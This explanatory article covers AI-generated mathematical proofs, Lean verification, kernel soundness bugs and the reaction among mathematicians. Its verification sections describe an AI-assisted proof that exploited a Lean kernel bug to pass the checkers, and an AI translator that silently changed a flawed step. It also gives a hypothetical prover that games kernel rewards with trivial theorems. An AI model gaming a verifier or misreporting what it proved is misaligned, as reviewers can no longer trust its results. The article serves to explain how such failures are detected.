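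OpenAI's October release has a simpler kind of mismatch. By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code don't have the paper's main theorem stated in that code at all. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

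OpenAI never claimed that all the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. Still, anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" would be wrong about roughly one result in eight. Buzzard also wrote that nobody had yet worked through the four questions for many of the other 250 or so, although he had no reason to expect failures.

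### Does the code compile?

Code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error. For a small project, anyone can test this in minutes. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a much larger machine.

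A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so that authors can work on the rest first. The checkmarks on the screen can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The bug was outside the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The right test is to build the whole project from a clean copy and then list the axioms that the final theorem depends on, which also exposes any `sorry`.

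### Does it prove that statement?

A Lean theorem can mean something different from what it appears to mean, because Lean lets authors redefine almost everything, including symbols. If a file redefines + to mean "take the second number", then 1 + 0 = 0 is true. In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean users considered a case like this, in which "1 + 0 = 0" passed the standard checks. The kernel had made no mistake, and the proof needed no suspicious axioms. In a project with millions of lines, a reader could easily miss one line that changes a definition.

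Jason Rute, one of the users, wanted a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement. He was willing to let it reject some honest proofs, but thought people should treat any wrong proof it accepted as seriously as a kernel bug.

A tool called `comparator` now checks a submitted proof against a short "challenge" file. Someone writes this file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof and imports only Mathlib. The tool checks that the submission proves the same statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. It compares one formal statement with another, so if the challenge file itself relies on 1/0 = 0, `comparator` will accept the proof of `has_solution`.

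### Does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

If the kernel accepts a false proof, the other tests are of little use. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described the best-known case in a post-mortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so the same trick could also "prove" the conjecture. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of his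 report.

The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is "nested" because the type appears inside a list in its own definition, and the kernel converts it to a simpler form before checking it. Some containers also have a "phantom" parameter, which users must fill in but which has no effect on the contents. The conversion dropped whatever the user had put there, so the kernel never checked it. That parameter could therefore contain an expression that broke Lean's typing rules, and code could derive a contradiction from it.

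Normal Lean code can't trigger the bug, because Lean's outer layers check the same expression first. An exploit has to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt the proofs in Mathlib, but some reason to doubt code from a prover that has learned to get the kernel to accept its output by any means.

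The usual precautions failed too. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even against `comparator`. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The version of nanoda that accepted it was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's users had just reported and fixed. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. He thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

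AI systems found several other kernel bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin discovered one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required malicious code running alongside the kernel, and Lean (2026) reported that it didn't affect people who used `comparator`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another that the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The 21 August release notes from Lean (2026) describe that bug and some of the others in the table.

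| Kernel bug | Independent checkers that avoided it | Independent checkers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters in nested types | nanoda, once its own bug was fixed | lean4lean |
| A shortcut that reused earlier comparisons | nanoda | None reported |
| A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | lean4lean, the developers believe | nanoda |
| A memory error on machines with at least 18 GB free | nanoda | None reported |

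Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* also points out that independent kernels are unlikely to share a given bug. However, nanoda and lean4lean each shared one with the official kernel. Lean4lean missed the phantom parameters because its author had copied that part of the official design. Each bug in the table was absent from at least one current checker, so the best test is to run several up-to-date checkers that different people wrote in different ways.

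A proof that a checker is correct can rule out bugs that nobody has thought of yet. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes such proofs for parts of a kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have a complete proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent.

### Navier–Stokes: the right theorem with a different proof

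The answers to all four questions can be reassuring even if the accompanying paper is wrong, because the questions concern the theorem and the Lean code, and Lean does not check the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof to translate into Lean, which claimed to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. Astra returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and it compiled. Lean had therefore confirmed the theorem without checking the argument they had asked Astra to translate.

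Lean can accept a formalization even when the written proof it came from contains an error. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong, the system is likely to replace it, and nothing in the process records the change.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One step of the paper solves an equation *N*φ = *F* for the unknown φ, where *N* takes the rate of change in a fixed direction. The step needs a guarantee that φ and its derivatives are small if *F* and enough of its derivatives are small. The paper and the code differ on how many derivatives are enough:

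- **Paper:** controlling *m* derivatives of φ takes *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*.
- **Lean code:** controlling *m* derivatives of φ takes *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

The extra derivative comes from a sum over waves. We can write *F* as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about *k*, while each extra derivative of *F* that we control reduces the bound on that wave by a factor of *k*. With four extra derivatives, the wave therefore contributes at most about 1/*k*³. The waves spread over two dimensions, so the total is finite if the power of *k* is above 2. A power of 3 is enough, but the Lean proof uses 4, which requires one more derivative.

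This mismatch is probably harmless. *F* is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order and both guarantees apply to it. But the Lean guarantee is weaker than the paper's, so the code doesn't confirm the paper's claim.

The other mismatch is that the Lean proof uses a different method from the paper's. To show that two solutions of the same problem have the same velocity, the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof combines an easier fact about these operators with another inequality, and gets a bound with an extra term that measures how sharply the velocity varies. The paper's bound doesn't follow from the Lean bound. The Lean proof is arguably better here because it doesn't depend on the cited theorem.

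None of this shows that the theorem is false. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run their own checkers on the code and that it passed (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*). Hansen says, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," but he doesn't say that it is correct either (Reed 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*).

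According to Reed, Hansen considers it entirely possible that the paper and the Lean code both solve the problem. Even then, they would be two different proofs, and the Lean check wouldn't show that the paper's proof is correct. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offered "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", which most readers would take to mean two versions of one argument. In its code repository, OpenAI more carefully describes the code as formalizing the paper's "results".

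Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but a program could still do well on nearly all real papers. Human referees also have to resolve ambiguities, and nobody has shown that they always can.

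### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof was released without a paper, so, as Torres points out, the code had no written argument to depart from. That left the four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the release.

For the statement of the theorem, Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under this definition, if the zeta function is zero at a number *s*, then *s* has real part 1/2, unless *s* is a negative even integer or 1. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there on paper, but Lean's version must have one, much as Lean sets 1/0 to 0. Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed this short definition before there was any proof it could have been written to fit.

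**Compilation.** All 175,187 modules (separate code files) compiled without errors. Sutherland also found that 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Both `comparator` and a separate tool built into con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in the file. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, one that treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and one that lets mathematicians treat related objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

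**The kernel.** Several checkers examined the whole proof.

| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the proof in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the proof in just over 3 minutes, using 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, after Sutherland raised a time limit for five of them |
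| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, because they didn't support one type in the proof |

The older versions couldn't read part of the proof, but they had not found an error. Lean's own kernel was still checking the full export when Sutherland last updated his list that evening. The next day, the communities reported that both the kernel and con-ron had accepted the export.

Most of these programs read an export, a 62-gigabyte file containing the finished proof as plain data. Any code hidden in Alpöge's files could not run from the export, so it couldn't interfere with the checkers. Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which had the bug that Trail of Bits found, but the bug didn't affect the independent checkers because they didn't use anything that Lean displayed on a screen.

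Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to help run his checks, and the proof also came from Anthropic's model. That would be a serious weakness if nobody else had checked the proof, but he published the files, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks without compiling Alpöge's code. It is very unlikely that the theorem is unproved, because either Mathlib's short definition would have to be wrong or a flawed proof would have to pass every one of these checkers, including two that have been proved correct.

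The certificate covers only the Lean code, so it does not show that the long prose accounts of the proof, which AI systems have since helped to write, are correct. These accounts could depart from the code, as OpenAI's paper does. Bastounis and colleagues warn that such mismatches can also arise when a Lean proof is translated back into prose. A mistake in one of the accounts would not count against the theorem.

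### Who can do without a referee

How much trust a check deserves depends partly on who wrote the code.

| What someone has checked | Trust it earns |
|---|---|
| The editor shows no errors | Little, for code from a stranger or an AI system |
| The code compiles from a clean copy, with only standard axioms | A lot for a careful human author, less for an AI system |
| `comparator` also matches the theorem to a trusted statement | Enough for most purposes, unless the code exploits a kernel bug |
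| Several current, independent checkers also accept the export | More than referees can give for a long proof |

All four rows assume that an expert has read the formal statement. Without that, even the last row shows only that some theorem is true, perhaps not the intended one. For much of the October release, reading the statement is the quickest useful step left, since a specialist may need a few minutes for a nine-line statement but weeks for a hundred-page proof.

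The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. This is very weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, because all three failed due to the same mistake and so count as one case.

A full check replaces refereeing for mathematicians who only want to use the theorem. For example, number theorists have many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Once a proof of the hypothesis passes a full check, they can drop that condition without waiting for a journal. The check gives them better grounds for relying on the theorem than the twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture proof could offer after four years.

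A successful Lean check replaces only part of a journal's refereeing. Referees also judge whether a result is new and worth publishing, and whether the author has credited earlier work. In the First Proof trial, one AI system closely followed Richard Schwartz's published argument without citing it. A Lean version of that solution could pass every test in the table.

A successful Lean check replaces much less human checking for someone who wants to learn from the written proof or borrow a lemma from it. A mathematician who needs the Navier–Stokes paper's guarantee with *m* + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code, which proves it only with *m* + 5. Someone still has to check that page of the paper.

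## Choosing problems and understanding the answers

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Mathematical research also requires somebody to choose the statement beforehand and people to learn something from the proof afterwards. Neither job has a success rate like the one Epoch calculated for open problems. Most of the evidence is testimony from mathematicians whose careers are at stake and from companies that sell models.

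### Why a kernel can't reward an interesting theorem

Suppose a company lets a prover choose its own theorems and rewards it each time the kernel accepts a proof. The prover can collect unlimited rewards by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 and so on. If the company rules out anything already in print, the prover can move on to 48,271 × 90,533 = 4,370,118,443, which is true and which probably nobody had written down before. Extra rewards for long proofs wouldn't help, because the prover could use longer numbers.

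A theorem is interesting mostly for reasons outside its proof. Other results may follow from it, its method may work elsewhere, or it may answer a question people already had. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) points out that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a complete proof but may disagree about which mathematics is interesting or fruitful. Anyone training a model to have good taste would therefore have to choose which mathematicians' taste it should learn.

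The value of an idea can also take a long time to become clear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets moving in circles around the Sun predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's model, which had the Earth at the centre. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured the worse theory. Reinforcement learning needs a score soon after each attempt, and nobody knows how to score an idea whose value may not be clear for decades.

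### What machines have proposed

Programs have been proposing mathematics for about fifty years. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, started with simple concepts about sets, combined them using rules of thumb, and scored each new concept for interest. It reached the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing good ideas, and critics argued that Lenat had built much of its success into the rules.

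In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). It discarded any conjecture that failed on a stored example or added no information about the stored examples beyond what earlier conjectures gave. One surviving conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the largest number of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. So a simple filter was enough to produce at least one conjecture that a leading researcher thought worth proving.

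Simon Colton's program HR, developed from the late 1990s, measured interest more directly. It rated concepts higher if they were new to it, simple to define, and true of more than a few objects but not all. HR produced the concept of numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 12, which has six. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had already defined them. This supports HR's measure, since people had picked out the same idea. It also shows that a program needs to know the literature to judge novelty, which gives language models a large advantage over HR.

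More recent systems have mostly worked with people. In 2021 Google DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from geometric measurements. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, two mathematicians at Oxford, looked at which measurements the network relied on and guessed a formula. Their first guess was false, but they proved a corrected version. AlphaEvolve searches for constructions, but people have to write the program that scores its answers. Mathematicians also chose the 67 problems in the test described earlier. AlphaEvolve's constructions can still lead to a new question if someone notices a pattern in them.

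Some provers set their own problems. Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in 2024, starts from axioms and invents statements to prove. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) trains one model to write conjectures and another to prove them. Both systems favour statements that are hard but within reach, much as AlphaProof's training favoured problems it solved only some of the time. This criterion measures how useful a statement is for training a particular prover at its current level, not whether a mathematician would want to know it. A statement loses this value once the prover improves.

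One aim of China's Yau Laboratory Alliance, which started in October 2026 with eight institutions, is to generate conjectures, according to The Indian Express.

### Who chose the problems in recent AI work

| Work | Who chose the problems |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A committee |
| First Proof | Mathematicians, from their own unpublished research |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Thomas Bloom, from problems that Erdős posed |
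| The 200 new conjectures | Mathematicians posed them in papers, and researchers drew a random sample |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems |

No one has reported that a model chose the main problem in any of these cases. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI began using its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. A rival's progress, which is unrelated to mathematical interest, therefore helped determine how millions of dollars of computing were used. The October release is harder to classify, because a model could have helped compile the list of 4,000 or suggested some of the further consequences that OpenAI published with the main results.

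Models choose smaller questions all the time. Seed-Prover makes thousands of conjectures while working towards an olympiad proof, and the agent leading the second Fermat run decided which statements to put off. These choices are easier because the goal is fixed. A lemma is useful if the theorem follows from it, and the kernel can check whether it does.

The claim that people still choose the problems is therefore true of 2026, at least for the main targets, but it is much weaker as a claim about what AI can't do. AI companies had good reasons to use known problems. If a model answered a question it had posed itself, outsiders couldn't tell how hard the question had been, and the answer would make a poor advertisement. A better test would be to let models pose questions for a few years and see how many of them mathematicians take up. Graffiti passed a small version of this test in the 1980s,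 so it would be rash to assume that current models would fail it.

People may also keep the job of choosing problems but do it badly. The Leiden Declaration, an earlier open statement about AI in mathematics, warns that the field could lose control of its research agenda if technical feasibility or commercial interests shape it, according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. A mathematician who wants quick results will tend to pick questions that suit the models, much as AlphaEvolve's testers picked problems whose solutions could be scored.

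Tao suggests a more hopeful change. In a November talk covered by FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, he compared current research to medicine with only case studies. With AI, mathematicians could test one method on a thousand problems to see where it works, which until now would have taken a thousand graduate students. Choosing a problem would then partly mean choosing a large group of problems, and failures would be as useful as successes.

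### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston's 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" is the classic statement that mathematics is for human understanding. Thurston thought the right starting question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his remark that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

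One of his examples is the derivative. It is the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, a rule that turns *x*² into 2*x*, and what a curve looks like under a powerful enough microscope. The formal definition covers all of these, but a student who knows only the definition will struggle to see when a derivative might help. People who understand the subject can switch between these ways of thinking about it, but a formal proof contains none of them.

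Thurston also wrote that people began leaving the study of foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, within a few years of his proving a series of theorems about them. He had expected the field to grow, and he thought there was plenty left to do, but people were advising students to stay away because they heard he was solving all the open problems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought and left more theorems for others to prove, and a large community formed around that work.

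This is one man's account of his own career, and people also leave fields for other reasons. Still, it is the closest precedent for what AI companies are doing now, and nobody questioned his theorems. If one unusually productive person could scare people away from a subject by settling its questions too fast, a company that settles hundreds in a day could scare away more. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes Thurston's view further and calls theorems and proofs "the residue of the work".

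### Tao's lecture and the medallists' letter

Tao gave his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release. He had planned it more than a year earlier as a talk called "Machine Assisted Proof", but recent events changed it significantly. He argued that mathematics had always operated under "proof scarcity", meaning that proofs were hard to find. Anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly understood something new, so it made sense to reward solutions. AI has brought "proof abundance", in which people can get a solution without the understanding. Solving problems was a proxy for the real goals, and Tao now thinks it is actively harmful to keep optimizing the proxy alone.

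The same idea explains why he put the Lean-only Riemann proof last in his ranking of the November results, which Torres summarized. Tao has also said that a finished proof leaves out the knowledge around it, which he calls a "penumbra", according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A person who spends years on a problem learns why other approaches fail and which steps matter, and this affects how they write the proof. An AI system may try just as many approaches, but readers usually see only the one that worked.

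Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had made many of these points on 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that a solution to a famous problem used to start a long process, in which people discuss and simplify the proof until a student can learn it from a textbook. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. If no mathematicians are willing to develop the ideas, those ideas never become part of mathematics. The medallists also warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop.

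The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The signatures are good evidence of how widely mathematicians share the worry. They do little to show that the harm is happening, because the signatories chose themselves and the letter contains an argument but no data. Little data existed, since AI systems had been solving major problems for only a few months.

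The medallists wrote that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study. They did not ask companies to stop, but wrote that the outcome depends on the people who control AI.

### The advisory group and the association

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter, and Timothy Gowers, who did not. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) responded to suspicions about the group, explaining that members take no money from AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

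AGMAI received over 600 replies to a survey and published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before OpenAI's release. It recommends that if a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it and give talks in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should use its models to search for related work and write a readable version, then pay for people to work out what the proof means. Existing non-profit institutions should distribute the money, so that companies can't decide which results people study.

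The group's more technical recommendations can be compared with what OpenAI did.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 results |
| Estimate the computing cost of each result | Gave an average |
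| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Had Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Declined |

OpenAI had only a week to respond, and its release was more informative than most company announcements. But it left out the information outsiders would need to judge the success rate. Three weeks later OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result and kept the proof private. Mathematicians at the Royal Society told Hindustan Times that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress.

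The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) wants a more complete separation from AI and describes its main goal as protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Members promise not to work for those companies or publish text generated by AI models. They can also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members don't use AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose questions. By early October, 532 of the association's 808 members had joined the caucus, according to its *Members*.

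A few hundred people can't set the pace of a whole field, and they will probably lose a competition to solve open problems. But if Thurston is right about what mathematicians produce, they shouldn't be judged by that competition. A group that still works without AI also gives the rest of the field something to compare itself with. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, is much more favorable to AI than this group is, but it also recommends keeping opportunities to contribute without AI tools.

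### Those who are less worried

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his response, published by Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meaning of "understanding" has always changed. Nobody can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, yet mathematicians accept it. Interpreting an AI proof may also take many people, which he doesn't necessarily see as a fault.

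The comparison supports Nguyen's case less than it seems to. No single person understands the whole classification, but the mathematicians who wrote it each understood their own parts. When the Riemann proof appeared, it had large parts that nobody understood, not even Alpöge. Nguyen's argument therefore depends on whether people and machines can develop that understanding afterwards.

There are some signs that they can. One of the most admired theorems in OpenAI's release, about the zeros of the zeta function, came in a 49-page paper. Within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. The short version may be useful only to specialists, but it suggests that the proof need not stay opaque for ever. Radziwiłł is not an enthusiast, and complained in remarks collected by The Algorithmic Bridge that the Riemann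 proof doesn't answer the question "why?"

Many people expect AI to do more of this work itself. According to AGMAI, language models can already greatly improve the first draft of an AI proof with ease, although perhaps not to a good human author's standard. In November Tao still thought that AI couldn't write a good textbook. Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discusses the idea that good writing needs a sense of what the reader is thinking, and that AI lacks this sense. These are judgements about current models, and similar judgements about proofs went out of date within months. But explanation is harder to train for than proof, because testing an explanation takes the time of a person who tries to understand it.

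Some mathematicians have already benefited. Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer, according to Vedomosti's summary of a Financial Times article. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Claude had taken 30 minutes to solve a problem he was stuck on. He was relieved not to go further down a dead end, and disconcerted by how little time it took.

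Both men had a question first and could use the answer. In October, Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his own work and simplified it, but gave no clear reason why the result was true. He said it was good, in purely mathematical terms, that the problem was solved, but he didn't know if anyone understood the proof.

The economist Filipe Campante gives a different reason for optimism, arguing that people who can interpret AI proofs will become more valuable. He bases this on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. One group had to guess which pictures were real and which were AI-generated. Afterwards they trusted all news less, including the newspaper, but they visited its website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. People want a reliable source more when reliable information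 is harder to find. The analogy with mathematics is loose, because readers choose their own newspaper, while universities and governments pay for mathematicians and might decide that a correct answer is enough without an interpretation.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for carrying on. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* argues that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications. In a reply quoted by Hindustan Times, the company also defended testing its internal models as a way to speed up the development of tools for mathematics and other sciences. A stronger argument is that unsolved problems are among the few fair tests left, since no model can have read the answers. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI had to choose problems that people were working on, or announce the results before anyone understood them.

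Jeremy Avigad, who has worked on formal proof for decades, thinks outsiders exaggerate mathematicians' gloom. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he describes surprising people at a meeting of science start-ups by telling them he found the community's response generally positive and encouraging. The blogger profbachman is more critical in *The Leiden Declaration*. He thinks mathematicians are defending their culture more than their values, and should be working out new ways to recognise what people contribute.

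### New things to reward

Several mathematicians want to broaden what earns academic credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have had. The Harvard summit's participants want hiring committees to count exposition, new questions and formalization as well as theorems. They also want credit for people who turn an AI proof into readable mathematics, and for anyone whose proof overlaps with one that AI produced. They suggest that departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans, perhaps because anyone who reads a good plan now knows which problem to give an AI model.

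These proposals would reward people for the work that has become scarce. But explanations have no equivalent of the kernel that checks formal proofs. A committee can count theorems quickly, if crudely, but it has to read an explanation to judge its quality. Any new measure would also be vulnerable to the problem Tao describes. If universities start to reward explanations, people will use AI to mass-produce them, and explanations may become as poor a sign of understanding as proofs are now.

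### Refereeing, training and access

A fairly small rise in output can cause long delays in refereeing. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and its referees can handle exactly 100. If submissions rise to 150, the backlog grows by 50 papers a month. After two years, 1,200 papers are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year before anyone looks at it. The delay keeps growing until the journal finds more referees or rejects more papers unread.

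Referees are mostly unpaid, and some object to checking proofs for AI companies. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that nobody should saddle the community with a "deluge of unverified proofs". Vamsi Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, expects the journal system to collapse if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Lean could do much of the checking, but the more correct papers there are, the more work it takes to decide which are worth reading.

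Supervisors often give students new but manageable problems so that the students learn to do research and have something to publish. AI is now good at these problems. Pingali said that OpenAI's model had solved "entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao worries some will lose years of work.

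Students can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, just as they have always learned by proving old theorems again. But they lose the publication, and with it the chance of a job. Departments can fix this by changing what they reward, which is why the Harvard proposals matter most to people at the start of their careers. A harder problem is that students may stop practising. Tao advises them to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He leaves coding and literature searches to AI and does the mathematics himself. If too few students do the same, fewer people in ten or twenty years will be able to understand a difficult proof, however well AI explains it.

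Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who supervises Kim, considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. But she warns of inequality if AI companies take over the institutions of mathematics. Sundararajan doubts that ordinary academics will get systems comparable to those that companies spend millions of dollars to run.

Unequal access also makes results harder to absorb. When a mathematician proves an important theorem, colleagues invite them to give talks and ask why they chose a particular lemma or what happens if they drop an assumption. When an unreleased model finds a proof, only the company's staff can ask it such questions. Everyone else has to start from the manuscript or the Lean code. Tao noted that outsiders can at least ask a human author about the Riemann proof.

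## Mathematics compared with other fields

AI researchers did not expect mathematics to be the first field AI transformed. In surveys between 2016 and 2023, they predicted that AI would fold laundry, wire a house and replace surgeons sooner. They were wrong about mathematics, but their mistake doesn't prove that mathematics was transformed first, because AI has also changed programming, AI research and parts of biology.

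### What AI researchers forecast

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The table shows how many years the researchers thought it would take to reach an even chance that AI could do each thing listed.

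| Survey | Milestone | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 6 |
| 2016 | Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 8 |
| 2016 | Match the best contestants in the Putnam competition | 34 |
| 2016 | Work as a surgeon | 37 |
| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 43 |
| 2016 | Work as an AI researcher | 80 to 124, depending on where respondents had studied |
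| 2023 | Build a website that takes payments | 5 or less |
| 2023 | Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| 2023 | Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and the two in mathematics came last. Some respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare. That category includes programmers, so many respondents may have thought that their own work was hard to automate.

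The researchers may have ranked mathematics low because they judged tasks by how hard people find them. Most people can fold a shirt and very few can prove a publishable theorem, but folding is hard for a robot because the cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because only 31 people answered the 2016 question about mathematical research and the wording of questions strongly affected the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year expected AI to beat people at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability for a fixed year implied 34 years. Questions about whole occupations also drew much later dates than questions about tasks. The surgery forecast is more striking for this reason, since surgery was treated as an occupation and was still expected earlier than proving theorems.

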